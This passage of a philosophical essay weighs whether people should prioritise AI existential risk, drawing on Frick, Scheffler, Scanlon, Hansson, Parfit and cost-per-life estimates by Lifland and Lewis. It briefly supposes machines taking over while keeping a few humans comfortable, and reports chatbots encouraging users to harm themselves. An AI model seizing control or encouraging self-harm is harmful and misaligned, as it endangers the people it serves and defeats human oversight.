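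Philosophers disagree about how well Cohen defended the bias. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) argues that his examples don't favour his view over standard theories of value, but that a different example does for readers who share his attitude. Jacob Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, finds problems in two versions of the view and defends a third, "object-affecting" version, which resembles the person-affecting view of welfare. On this version, destroying a valuable thing does something bad to it, whereas a replacement that never comes to exist has lost nothing.

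Even a sound defence wouldn't settle how strong the bias should be. Cohen said that it wasn't absolute. He also asked readers not to expect him to say how far our practice should honour it when it conflicts with other truths, in a passage that Harry Brighouse quotes and partly disputes in *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007). So someone could accept everything Cohen wrote and still prioritise a hospital extension over AI safety.

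Johann Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, applies a similar idea to extinction. One reason to keep humanity going is that we should maximise the number of happy lives, other things being equal. Frick prefers a different reason, which is that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is the right response to that value. Similarly, people who value tigers try to keep the species alive, but they don't feel obliged to breed as many tigers as the Earth could feed.

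On Frick's view, the last 1% of deaths in Parfit's example matter a great deal because they would end humanity and everything that gives it final value. This reason does not depend on the 10¹⁶ lives that might follow if those 80 million people survived.

His view also suits people who think that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. Philosophers call this the intuition of neutrality. It is less innocent than it sounds, as the economist and philosopher John Broome showed with what he calls the greediness objection. Compare three worlds:

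| World | Existing person's welfare | Extra person's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Doesn't exist |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

C seems better than B, because it contains more welfare and shares it more equally. By neutrality, B is no worse than A. So C can't be worse than A, because if A were better than C, it would also be better than B. But C differs from A only by a real loss to the existing person and an addition that was supposed not to count, so the addition has somehow cancelled the loss. Anyone who wants to care about humanity's survival while staying neutral about extra lives has to accept this result or find a fault in one of the steps.

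A more practical difficulty is what "humanity" means. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that people often talk about humanity as if it were a corporate body, separate from the humans who make it up, and that Frick does not specify what would count as its survival. This matters for AI because some existential catastrophes leave people alive. If machines took over and kept a few thousand humans in comfort, the species would survive, but much of what Frick's readers value in humanity would probably be gone. Frick would need to specify what we are trying to preserve before his argument could count as strongly against that outcome as against extinction.

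### Does everyone have the same reason?

Cohen and Frick each defend a particular value. In *Existential risk as common cause* (2018), written for effective altruists, Gavin Leech tried to make an argument that doesn't depend on one. He imagined someone who thinks that only art makes life worth living. This person has reason to reduce existential risk rather than simply spend their life in galleries, because the end of the world would destroy all art and prevent any more. The same argument works for friendship, knowledge, justice or tradition, and Leech borrowed a list of well over a hundred candidates, including punctuality.

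He saw that it would be dull to conclude only that most people have some reason to want the world to continue. The interesting claim is that preventing its end should come before promoting art or friendship directly, and this depends on how far ahead a person's concern reaches. Suppose, using invented figures, that a patron can pay for a gallery that adds a millionth to the world's enjoyment of art for 20 years, or can spend the same money lowering the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million. If she cares about the next century, the gallery does 20 times as much for art. If she cares about the next billion years, reducing the risk does 500,000 times as much. The two options are equal at 2,000 years, and her love of art alone doesn't determine which period she should use.

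Leech gave his argument 70% confidence and listed the people who could ignore it. One group is "parochialists", who think that their duties to those close to them outweigh their duties to any number of distant strangers. Another is people who think that values should be honoured more than promoted. A person who honours honesty tells the truth herself, but doesn't try to maximise the number of truths told by everyone. The mother visits her father at weekends because he is her father, and it would be odd to tell her that working on AI policy could produce more filial devotion in the long run. People with ordinary values often belong to one of these groups and sometimes to both, so Leech's exceptions cover many of the people he most needed to persuade.

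He did suggest that a chance of extinction of about 1% within one lifetime might be enough to persuade people who ignore future generations. This is again the argument from danger to people alive today, and its strength depends on the estimates behind it. Readers who replied to Leech cited costs per present-day life saved ranging from $100,000, for work on existential risk in general, to between $3 and $1,000 for work on AI. A malaria charity could save a life for about $3,500.

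Another reader pointed out that extinction would also end cruelty, racism and pain, so people who most want to end those could use the same argument to favor extinction. Leech answered that most people expect the good in the world to outweigh the bad. A Christian in the same discussion thought that believers should worry somewhat less about extinction than atheists do, since God may act where people fail, but he agreed that the far future deserves more attention than it gets.

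### If nobody came after us

Scheffler makes a stronger claim than any of these. He thinks much of what people do now would lose its point for them if they knew nobody would live after them. He uses "the afterlife" to mean only that other people will go on living on Earth after we die.

Scheffler begins with a doomsday scenario in which you live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid destroys the Earth thirty days after your death. He doubts that many people would be indifferent to this because they would already be dead, which suggests that we care about things we will never experience. He also doubts that many would weigh the end of love and art against the end of torture before deciding how to feel, since most would simply be appalled.

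He then considers what they would do with the rest of their lives. A scientist looking for a cure for cancer might well stop, because the cure may be decades away and most of its value lies in sparing many people over a long time. The same goes for reforming a parliament or planting a forest. Fewer people would want children. Novelists and historians might carry on, though Scheffler isn't sure. The cancer scientist already knows that she will probably die before anyone finds a cure, and this doesn't undermine her work, but the deaths of everyone else would. He concludes that in some respects other people's survival matters more to us than our own.

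Part of this may seem obvious, since nobody pursues a goal they know is unreachable. Scheffler agrees, but says it is surprising how willingly people work towards goals that won't be reached until after they die.

The doomsday scenario also kills everyone you love, which alone would explain much of the horror. So Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody dies early but the human race is coming to an end because no baby has been born for more than 25 years. People in the book sink into apathy, and even sex, food and music lose much of their appeal. Scheffler doesn't rely on every detail of the novel, but his "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to take part in them and become emotionally detached from them.

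If the conjecture is true, we are less selfish than we think. Everyone now alive will die before very long, and we don't treat that as an emergency. But the news that no more children would ever be born would be a catastrophe to us, even though the missing people are strangers who don't have identities yet.

One could reply that the infertile world comes as a shock, while we have always known that we would die. Scheffler accepts that disappointment would add to the distress, but he thinks people who grew up knowing they were the last generation would lack confidence in their activities from the start.

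A selfish explanation is harder to dismiss. The last generation would grow old with nobody to grow food, run the power stations or nurse them, and they could dread that without caring about posterity. We can test this explanation by supposing that reliable machines would do all the work. If a comfortable old age in an emptying world still seems terrible, selfish fear can't be the whole explanation. It does seem terrible to many people, but no one has been able to run the experiment, and a novel is weak evidence of how billions of people would behave.

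J. D. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argues that value and meaning might survive both scenarios fairly well. People told they have a year to live often turn to their families or to music, and don't find these worthless. The last generation could do the same. They might also find enough worth doing to make up for what they had lost, and still be right to lament that nobody would follow them.

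Mark Johnston, reviewing Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* in *Boston Review*, saw a deeper problem with Scheffler's view. Humanity will end one day, if only because the sun will make the Earth uninhabitable. If each generation's projects get their value from the projects of the next, the last generation's projects have none, so neither do those of the generation before, and so on back to ours. Scheffler could avoid this conclusion by making a weaker claim. Perhaps people need only a reasonable expectation that humanity will continue for some time, and only part of the value of what they do depends on it. Both seem true of the cancer researcher, who wouldn't stop working after hearing that the Earth has a billion years left.

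This weaker claim is still useful, but it can't support longtermist calculations, because a world of a few million people that lasted for several centuries might be enough to keep the researcher working. A sudden AI catastrophe also wouldn't make anyone's life feel pointless, because nobody would be left to feel it. In that case, Scheffler's scenarios are better evidence that people already care whether others come after them than that the catastrophe would do further harm to the living. The harm he describes would occur if people lost control slowly and could see the end coming, or if they came to believe, as some young people say they do, that they have no future to plan for.

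### Russian roulette

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, has accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette with every human being on Earth, without permission. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers kills about 17% of the time. A 10% risk is one bullet in ten chambers, and a 2% risk is one in fifty. Most parents would not let a stranger point even a fifty-chamber revolver at their child and pull the trigger for money. If he did it in secret and the gun didn't fire, they would still say he had wronged the child.

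People can reach that judgement without any view about future generations and with hardly any arithmetic. Someone who exposes another person to a serious danger treats that person's life as if it were their own to risk. This also explains why developers, who have a duty not to create the danger, owe people more than the mother does, who may have some reason to help reduce a danger that others create.

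The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism offers a test for such cases. According to his *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. We compare people's objections one at a time and don't add them together. In his best-known example, a technician named Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station, getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we must free him at once, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones suffers.

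Risk makes the comparison harder. Suppose a vaccine spares 100 million children a miserable fortnight in bed but kills one child in ten million, or about ten in total. The vaccine looks wrong if we compare what eventually happens to each person, because no fortnight in bed is as serious as a death. But if we compare each child's prospects beforehand, every child gains from taking it. Frick defended the second method in a 2015 paper, *Contractualism and Social Risk*, partly because the first would rule out too much of ordinary life.

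An AI catastrophe would kill everyone or almost everyone together, so it wouldn't sacrifice an unlucky few for the rest. Under Frick's method, the test is whether each person's share of the benefits could justify their share of the risk. A ten-year-old who would otherwise live another 75 years loses 7.5 years on average from a 10% chance of death. If a pause in development would remove that risk and still let her have the benefits later, she has a strong objection to going ahead now.

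A man with a year to live would lose only about five weeks on average from the same 10% risk. If rapid progress gave him a 20% chance of 20 more years, he could expect to gain more than three years, so he would have a serious objection to the pause. With these invented numbers, the child's complaint is stronger. But if the risk were 1%, she would lose only nine months on average, and his complaint would be stronger. So even a test that doesn't add up people's interests depends on the disputed probabilities.

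Developers often say that if they stopped, someone less careful would carry on. This can be a good defence, because a company that really lowered the total risk by taking part could justify itself to the child. But every company can make that claim, and they can't all be right. A company that raised the chance of everyone's death from 9% to 10% would be responsible for 80 million deaths on average.

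### The risks we already accept

Drivers put the people whose houses they pass at a small risk without asking their permission. If every risk needed the consent of everyone exposed to it, one objector could ground all aircraft and close every chemical works. So lack of consent alone can't be what makes it wrong for AI developers to impose a risk.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested a better condition in 2003. A person has a right not to be exposed to danger by others, but the exposure is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition. The mother and other people endanger each other by driving, but they can all get to work. Legislatures set speed limits, and injured people can claim compensation.

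AI development does worse on most of these points. The mother doesn't expose the developers to any comparable danger. She can't move somewhere safe, and no insurer could pay anyone after extinction. The danger is also several times greater than the danger from road traffic, if Ord's estimate is roughly right. But she may use AI every day and benefit from the medicines it helps to discover. If the true risk were one in a million per century, it would be hard to say why AI should need her consent when air travel doesn't.

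The other objection is that people also die while we wait. Around 60 million people die every year, most of them from diseases and the effects of ageing that a sufficiently advanced AI might help to cure. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette. Unlike surgery, however, building superintelligence would risk the lives of people who haven't consented, and of their children.

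Many people would add that killing is worse than failing to save. A developer who causes a catastrophe kills people who would otherwise have lived, while someone who delays a cure leaves sick people as they were. This distinction supports a company's decision to wait. It gives less support to a government ban on development, because a ban uses force to stop others from attempting a rescue. If the rescue would have worked, the people who died waiting have a real complaint that the government did more than fail to save them.

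### Public buy-in

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. They include Russell and Hinton, as well as people who rarely agree, such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

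The signatories demand public buy-in as well as safety. Even if every expert agreed that superintelligence was controllable, the signatories would still want the public to decide whether to build something that could outperform people at almost all mental work. This fits the ordinary view that people should have a say in large changes to their lives, even changes for the better.

The statement doesn't define buy-in, and buy-in isn't the same as consent. If 60% of the world voted to accept a 10% risk, 3.2 billion people would face it without having agreed to it. Small children can't vote or consent. A vote in the United States alone would leave out about 96% of humanity. Under Scanlon's test, a majority can't make an unjustifiable risk acceptable, because one person's reasonable objection is enough to rule it out.

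A vote could still make the system fairer in Hansson's sense, because it would move the decision from a handful of executives to people who bear the danger and let them attach conditions, such as independent testing or a share of the profits. How much that achieves depends on whether voters understand what they are agreeing to, which is presumably why the signatories also ask for scientific consensus. A vote would not change the dying man's position, because under the statement, development would stay banned until the public approved it, and the ban would not require his approval.

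### What contractualism leaves out

Contractualism seems well suited to condemning a reckless AI company, but it supports fewer objections to extinction itself. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilisation would be lost, existing people would suffer pain or death, and they might suffer psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because people who are never born can't object to anything, and the loss of civilisation, considered apart from anyone who minds it, gives no particular person grounds for complaint.

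An AI that killed everyone would therefore commit 8 billion wrongs, one against each person, and the absence of later generations would not add to them. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls positions like this equivalence views. Torres contrasts them with further-loss views, on which extinction is also bad because of what is lost afterwards, and with pro-extinctionist views.

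Simon Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that Finneron-Burns and Frick both dismiss the unborn too quickly. Beard and Kaczmarek draw on an argument from Parfit's late work that coming into existence can be good for a person even though it isn't *better* for them than never existing, since someone who never exists isn't in any condition. If so, possible people might have some claim on us, though it could be much weaker than the claims of people already alive. The mother would probably find this strange, because she could explain to an existing child why she had taken a risk with his life, but there is no third child to whom she could explain why she stopped at two.

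These views differ most where nobody dies early. Suppose AI companions became so agreeable that people gradually stopped having children, and that everyone chose this freely and lived a long, contented life. Finneron-Burns's contractualist could find this wrong only if the last generations suffered from knowing they were the last, as Scheffler would expect. Frick would hold that something of great value had ended even if nobody complained.

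## The view that other duties come first for individuals

The mother might agree that humanity is worth preserving and that AI companies wrong her children by risking their lives, but still doubt that she should spend her weekends on the problem. She can't inspect a data centre or test a model. If she spent her Saturdays campaigning instead of visiting her father, the danger to her children would hardly change, but he would notice her absence at once.

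People can hold this view even if they put the existential risk from AI at 10% or 50%. They argue that one person can hardly change that risk, so someone who cares mainly about those close to her has little reason to give up much in trying. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Lifland (2022) wrote that anyone who really cared only about themselves, their family or a small community would very likely do better to enjoy life than to work on AI alignment.

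### What one act is worth

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from a study. A year of weekend campaigning is assumed to lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. The value of this reduction depends on whose lives the campaigner counts. The last column values each death prevented at $11.8 million, the US government figure.

| Whose lives count | How many people | Lives saved on average | Value |
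|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive, equally | 8 billion | 8 | $94.4 million |
| Her compatriots | 330 million | 0.33 | $3.9 million |
| Her loved ones | 10 | 0.00000001 | 12 cents |

If a year of weekends spent campaigning lowers the risk by one in a billion, it saves an expected one hundred-millionth of a life among her ten loved ones, which is worth 12 cents. This is true whether the overall risk is 2% or 50%.

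But nobody cares only about ten people. If the mother gives each stranger a thousandth of the weight she gives her own child, the campaign is worth about $94,000 to her. At a millionth, it is still worth $94. Strangers would matter less to her in total than her loved ones only if she gave each stranger about a billionth of the weight, and someone who supports a food bank plainly cares more than that.

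One can reply that ordinary concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people affected. A person who gives $50 after an earthquake that killed a thousand people doesn't feel that she should give $5 million after one that killed a hundred million. She may be failing to imagine the larger disaster, or she may have set aside a fixed amount of her life for helping strangers, however many need it. Someone who accepts the second explanation can accept every number in the table without concluding that she owes strangers more of her time or money.

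### Why her government is in a different position

If ten million people each did what the mother is considering, and the effects added up, they would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Among her ten loved ones, that would save a tenth of a life in expectation, which is worth $1.18 million. If taking part costs each person $100 in time and money, she should gladly accept an arrangement in which all ten million contribute.

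She can't make that arrangement, though. If the others take part, her family gets nearly all of the benefit whether or not she joins. If they don't, her $100 buys 12 cents' worth of safety. Everyone else is in the same position, so perhaps nobody acts. This is the collective action problem that Shulman and Thornley describe. It is also why she shouldn't spend, by herself, the $100,000 that Jones would expect an American to pay to remove a 1% risk of death. That is what the whole reduction is worth to her, and no private citizen can buy all of it.

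A government can fund such an effort because it can make everyone pay. In this example, the effort costs $1 billion, and cutting the risk by one percentage point saves an average of 3.3 million of the country's 330 million citizens, a benefit worth about $39 trillion. So a government can have an overwhelming reason to pay for something that no citizen has much reason to do alone, and neither is making a mistake. Partiality also affects them differently, because a parent who puts her own people first considers about ten people, while a government that does the same considers millions.

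Small countries have a milder version of the mother's problem. Iceland has about 400,000 people, so cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 4,000 of them on average, but Iceland could hardly do that without larger countries.

### Would her money do more good elsewhere?

The mother already gives money away. If she wanted to help strangers as well as her own town, she might ask whether AI safety is the best use of her next $100. Lifland put this question to the essays by Alexander and Nanda, which had suggested that people would work on existential risk even if they gave future people no weight. He left future people out and estimated what it costs to save one living person through different kinds of work:

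cost ÷ (people alive × total risk × share of the risk removed)

For AI he took Ord's 10% risk and an old estimate from 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, that another $100 million a year would remove a hundredth of it. He had to guess how long the spending would last, and chose 30 years:

$3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 0.10 × 0.01) = $375

He put the result beside rough figures for other causes.

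| Work | Cost per life saved, counting only the living |
|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $125 to $1,250 |
| AI | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 for the equivalent of one human life |
| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health, such as malaria nets | $4,500 |

Taken literally, the estimates imply that money spent on AI saves twelve times as many lives as money spent on malaria nets. Lifland thought many of the estimates were too fragile for a gap of ten or even a hundred times to mean much, so he called the causes approximately equal. He concluded that ranking existential risk far above the other causes may require caring about future people after all.

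The pandemic figure shows how uncertain the estimates are. Lifland began with a published estimate that $250 billion would remove 1% of the risk, or about $104,000 a life. The researchers had called this conservative, so he supposed the true cost might be ten to a hundred times lower, and used the figure a hundred times lower.

### What the comments turned up

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, expected the first billion dollars spent on reducing existential risk to achieve far more than later billions. He guessed that $10 billion might lower the risk by one percentage point and so save lives about twenty times more cheaply than the best health charities. The next percentage point might cost over $100 billion, which would remove most of that advantage. A new donor's money goes to the later work, where Todd thought returns were probably 10 to 100 times lower. If Lifland's figure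 of $375 a life applies to the early work, a new donor would pay between $3,750 and $37,500 to save a life, and malaria nets can do that for about the same or much less.

Lifland wasn't sure that AI safety had any easy early gains. He thought the field was so immature that its past work, apart from attracting and training people, might not have done more good than harm. If so, the $375 estimate is too optimistic even for the first donors.

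Another commenter noticed that the row for existential risk in general comes from a proposal rather than an estimate. A forum member who writes as Linch proposed a fund that would pay $100 million to $1 billion for each cut of 0.01 percentage points in the risk. That is what a fund should be willing to pay, and it doesn't show that anyone is offering the cut at that price. The commenter compared it to proposing that health charities should save a life for $500, which doesn't prove that any of them can. Linch defended the use of his numbers as a first guess, but said that many of them came from an afternoon of fairly clear thinking.

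The method also assumes that everyone alive today would still be alive when the catastrophe came. Over a century most of them will die of other causes, and someone who counts only present people can't count those born later. For a rough correction, suppose that the years people alive now have left are spread evenly from 0 to 80, and that the catastrophe is equally likely in any year of the century. On average, 40% of them would still be alive when it came, so the $375 figure rises to about $940. Because they would also be older, the years of life at stake fall further, to about 27% of the uncorrected figure. If the danger falls within the next ten years, about 94% of today's people would be alive on average, and the correction nearly disappears. The objection is therefore weaker for people who expect advanced AI soon than for people who worry about the whole century.

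Animal charities have a worse version of the same problem. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, so a campaign for better cages mostly helps hens that haven't hatched yet.

Alexander replied that the exercise missed how people choose. He wrote that a normal person choosing between saving everyone she loves and giving chickens bigger cages wouldn't decide by QALYs. That seems true, but the mother doesn't have that choice. Giving to AI safety would only make her loved ones very slightly more likely to survive, which is why the price matters.

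Lifland's main worry was honesty. He agreed that society should do much more about existential risk even if only living people count, but he thought that anyone who urges a person to spend her career on it should tell her if the advice depends on counting future people. Howie Lempel, who worked at 80,000 Hours, had posted that he probably wouldn't work on existential risk if he knew the world would end in a thousand years. He later warned against giving that statement much weight, but added that he also probably wouldn't work on existential risk if future people mattered only ten times as much as the present population. The journalist Matthew Yglesias found the focus on careers a bit eccentric, since most people are too old to be choosing one.

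### A much higher estimate

Four years before, Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, had made a similar calculation with gloomier assumptions. He wanted to test the common idea that reducing existential risk is worthless unless possible people count. He took a population of 7.6 billion with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so that extinction would cost each person 32.5 years, or 247 billion years in total. He assumed a 1% chance of extinction over the century, which is one in 10,000 each year, and supposed that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of one year's risk:

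247 billion × 0.000001 = 247,000 years of life

That is about $4,000 per year of life. When Lewis replaced his single figures with ranges, the average rose to $9,200, with a spread from $1,500 to $26,000.

The average cost per year of life is probably too pessimistic a guide for donors. With the same ranges, $1 billion saves an expected 330,000 years of life, or about $3,000 per year of life. The results differ because averaging the cost gives great weight to cases where the money achieves almost nothing. A donor who wants to save as many years as possible should use the average number of years saved.

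Either way, Lewis is right that reducing existential risk is a good buy compared with extra health spending in rich countries, but not as good as the best global health charities. American researchers use cost-effectiveness thresholds that start at $50,000 per QALY. If a $4,500 donation to a malaria charity saves a child who lives another 60 years, each year costs $75.

At Lewis's $9,200 per year of life, saving an average person's remaining 32.5 years costs about $300,000, or 800 times Lifland's $375 per life. Lewis and Lifland both count only people alive today, so the gap doesn't come from a difference in values. Lewis assumes a tenth of the risk that Lifland does, and assumes that removing 1% of the risk takes $100 billion over the century, compared with Lifland's $3 billion. Those two assumptions account for a factor of more than 300, and Lewis's way of averaging accounts for most of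 the rest.

Commenters on Lewis's essay gave some of the lower cost estimates. One supposed that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years and that another $1 billion could remove a hundredth of that risk, which works out at $125 per life saved. He wasn't quite that optimistic, but still preferred work on AI risk to work on poverty as a way to help people now alive. Another had helped to build a model in which a year of healthy life costs about £2. He now thought the figure should be 10 to 100 times higher, and admitted that the model's assumption about what research achieves had been "pulled from the air".

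Another commenter thought Lewis had left out a large benefit. Work that makes an engineered pandemic less likely to kill everyone also makes it less likely to kill 100 million people, and smaller pandemics like that are much more probable. The commenter wouldn't have been surprised if counting them made the work ten times more valuable. This point mainly strengthens the case for pandemic work, and it supports AI safety work only as far as the same research also prevents lesser accidents.

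Lewis also pointed out that someone who ignores possible people still has to decide which people to count. If only those alive today count, a bomb set to go off in a thousand years harms nobody who counts. Most people would reject that and say the bomb harms whoever is living there when it explodes. By the same reasoning, deaths from a catastrophe in 2100 count in full, including those of people born after today.

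None of this settles whether the mother should give her $100 to AI safety or to malaria nets. She supports her food bank because its visitors are her neighbours, even though it would do badly in a comparison of cost per life saved.

### What she already owes

Her visits to her father are also a duty rather than charity. Philosophers call this kind of duty a special obligation, one that a person owes to particular people because of a relationship, a promise or a job. W. D. Ross gave the classic defence of such duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Suppose keeping a promise to one man would do him 1,000 units of good, but breaking it would let you do 1,001 units of good for someone else. Ross thought it obvious that you should keep the promise. If Ross was right, the mother doesn't need to show that sitting with her father does more good than campaigning, because she has promised to come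 and he is her father.

Special obligations can give way. She would leave her father alone for an hour to pull a drowning child out of a river, and he would think badly of her if she didn't. The year of campaigning saves eight lives on average, compared with one for the rescue, but most people feel bound to save the child and not to campaign. The child will certainly drown without her help, and the rescue takes only an hour, while the campaign takes a year and will almost certainly change nothing.

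Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that differences like distance don't matter morally, and that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance, we should. The usual objection is that this is too demanding. After the mother has saved one child for $4,500, there will be another she could save, and she would have to keep giving until her own family was nearly as badly off as the people she was helping. Existential risk makes the demand harder to limit, because she could always do something more that might lower the chance of extinction by another billionth.

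Many moral philosophers therefore allow people to give their own lives extra weight. Samuel Scheffler proposed a version of this in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). A person may decline to do the most good if the loss to others is no more than a certain multiple of what she would lose by doing it. Scheffler didn't fix the multiple, and what the mother must do depends on it. If she has 40 years left and may count her own losses a thousand times over, she may refuse the campaign, which would save eight lives in expectation, only if her loss is equivalent to at least 0.008 of a life, or nearly four months. A year of weekends is 104 days, slightly less than that, so she would have to campaign. If she may count her losses a million times over, she may refuse the campaign if it would take more than about three hours.

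A multiple of a thousand already sounds selfish, yet it leaves her with almost no weekends, while a multiple of a million would let her walk past drowning children. This suggests that people have a different kind of limit in mind. They may think that a decent person owes strangers a reasonable share of her time and money over a lifetime and is free to decide how to use it, except when someone is drowning in front of her. On that view, she may give her share to reducing existential risk but doesn't have to.

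Some philosophers defend partiality as part of what makes a life worth living. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener argues that people who cared as much about the far future as about their contemporaries would lead less authentic and less meaningful lives. He thinks this undermines at least the strongest versions of longtermism. But he finds it plausible that we should do much more for the far future than we do now. His argument therefore gives the mother a reason to keep visiting her father, but it doesn't justify her doing nothing else.

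### Small shares of a large effect

So far the case for leaving AI to others has relied on how little one person can change. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that people often reason badly about such cases, and that a tiny chance deserves attention when the stakes are large enough. He allowed that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but argued that a nuclear engineer shouldn't ignore the same chance of killing a million people.

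He also imagined a thousand wounded men lying thirsty in the desert and a thousand people who each have a pint of water. If they all pour their water into a cart for the men, each man gets a pint. Each contributor adds only a thousandth of a pint to any one man's drink, which he may not notice. But her additions to all the drinks total a whole pint, so it would be absurd for her to keep her water on the ground that it helps nobody.

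These examples work against someone who cares about all the wounded men and thinks her pint makes no difference, but they are less effective against someone who cares mainly about ten of them. Her pint gives those ten a hundredth of a pint in total, and if her own child is thirsty, she has a good reason to keep the pint.

Parfit had a separate argument for her. Two parents can't communicate, and each can either save their own child from some harm or save the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. If both save their own child, as ordinary morality seems to require, both children end up worse off than if each parent had saved the other's. Parfit concluded that ordinary morality defeats itself in such cases, and that parents should do what is best for all their children. The ten million people who keep their $100 for their own families are in the same position as the two parents, because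 every family ends up in more danger than if no one had kept the money.

This is the best reply to the view that other duties come first, because it begins with a parent's love for her own children. But it depends on other people cooperating. If the other 9,999,999 won't pay, a mother who pays takes $100 from her children and gives them 12 cents. The argument gives her a strong reason to join an effort that others are joining, and to help set one up if that takes little sacrifice, but much less reason to start one at great personal sacrifice.

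The philosopher Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that each person need only do what she would have to do if everyone did their part, so she doesn't have to make up for those who do nothing. Shulman and Thornley's AI measures would cost each American about $3 a year, and their whole package about $120. Nobody would have to neglect a parent to pay that. Critics of Murphy's view object that if two children are drowning and the only other bystander walks away, you can't stop after saving one. But someone who accepts this objection could owe several times her share of the cost of the AI measures and still spend less on them than on her phone.

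A fair share works best as a tax, so the most useful thing an individual can do may be to vote for one. Gelman, Silver and Edlin, in *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (2012), estimate that one vote had, on average, about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election. Suppose one candidate would adopt policies that lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and the rival would do nothing. A vote for the first candidate is then worth a fifth of a cent to the voter's ten loved ones and about $65,000 to her compatriots. If she cares about each compatriot a thousandth as much as about her child, the benefit to compatriots is still worth about $65 to her, a fair return for an hour spent voting.

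She would have to pick the right candidate, which is harder. If she is only 60% sure which of the two would lower the risk and which would do nothing, the average benefit of her vote falls to a fifth of what it would be if she were certain, or $13 at the same weight. Writing to her representative or talking to her neighbours takes just as little effort, but she could also be wrong about what to support. An evening spent finding out what the candidates propose may therefore be worth more to her than a year of Saturdays spent protesting.

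### People who work in AI

An engineer at a leading AI company has some influence over the danger. If she finds a flaw that would have raised the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, reporting it saves 80,000 lives on average. But the reduction in her own family's risk is worth only about $1,200, which might not make up for losing her job. Her strong reasons to report the flaw come from her work. She is helping to create the danger, knows things that outsiders can't find out, and has colleagues who might listen. Other professions already recognise duties like this. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to put the public's safety first, and an engineer who approved an unsafe bridge couldn't justify it by saying that he had children to support.

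Whether she should resign is harder to say. Parfit warned against crediting people with a share of a result that would have happened without them. In one of his examples, four people are needed to rescue a hundred trapped miners. If you join three others, you may credit yourself with saving 25 lives. But if a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten people elsewhere by yourself, you should save the ten. Similarly, an engineer who leaves may change very little if someone equally careful replaces her, and may increase the danger if her replacement is careless.

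That reasoning shows only how much good her resignation would do. A getaway driver is guilty even if the robbers could easily have found another driver. Similarly, if the project wrongs the people it endangers, she also has a reason not to take part, regardless of who would replace her.

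## The view that present harms of AI deserve priority

Suppose the mother's sister loses her job as a translator to a chatbot. The same week, a school counsellor rings to say that one of the children has been telling another chatbot about hurting himself. If the mother had one evening a month for problems with AI, she would probably spend it on these. Many researchers who study AI's effects on society would agree with her and think governments should have the same priorities.

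Timnit Gebru is one of the best-known proponents of this view. She left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru and three colleagues replied in a DAIR statement (2023) that the call focused on imaginary digital minds and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants who face automated border surveillance, artists whose work companies have copied, and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering what AI systems produce.

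In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, Hao adds that executives are laying people off because they believe AI can do the work, whether or not it can, and that chatbots have encouraged users to harm themselves. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* also points to Lavender, a tool that the Israeli army reportedly used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza.

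People who hold this position usually make several claims together:

- People whom AI is harming now have a stronger claim to help than people it might harm later.
- They are often badly off already, so justice requires helping them first.
- Extinction from AI is very unlikely.
- Talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms and serves AI companies.

The claims about whom to help first are mainly about values, while the likelihood of extinction and the effects of talking about it are questions of fact.

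### People we can name

The economist Thomas Schelling noticed in 1968 that strangers will send money to save one sick little girl, but hardly react to news that a few more patients will die because hospitals are underfunded. The girl is an identified victim, while those patients are statistical victims because nobody can say beforehand who they will be.

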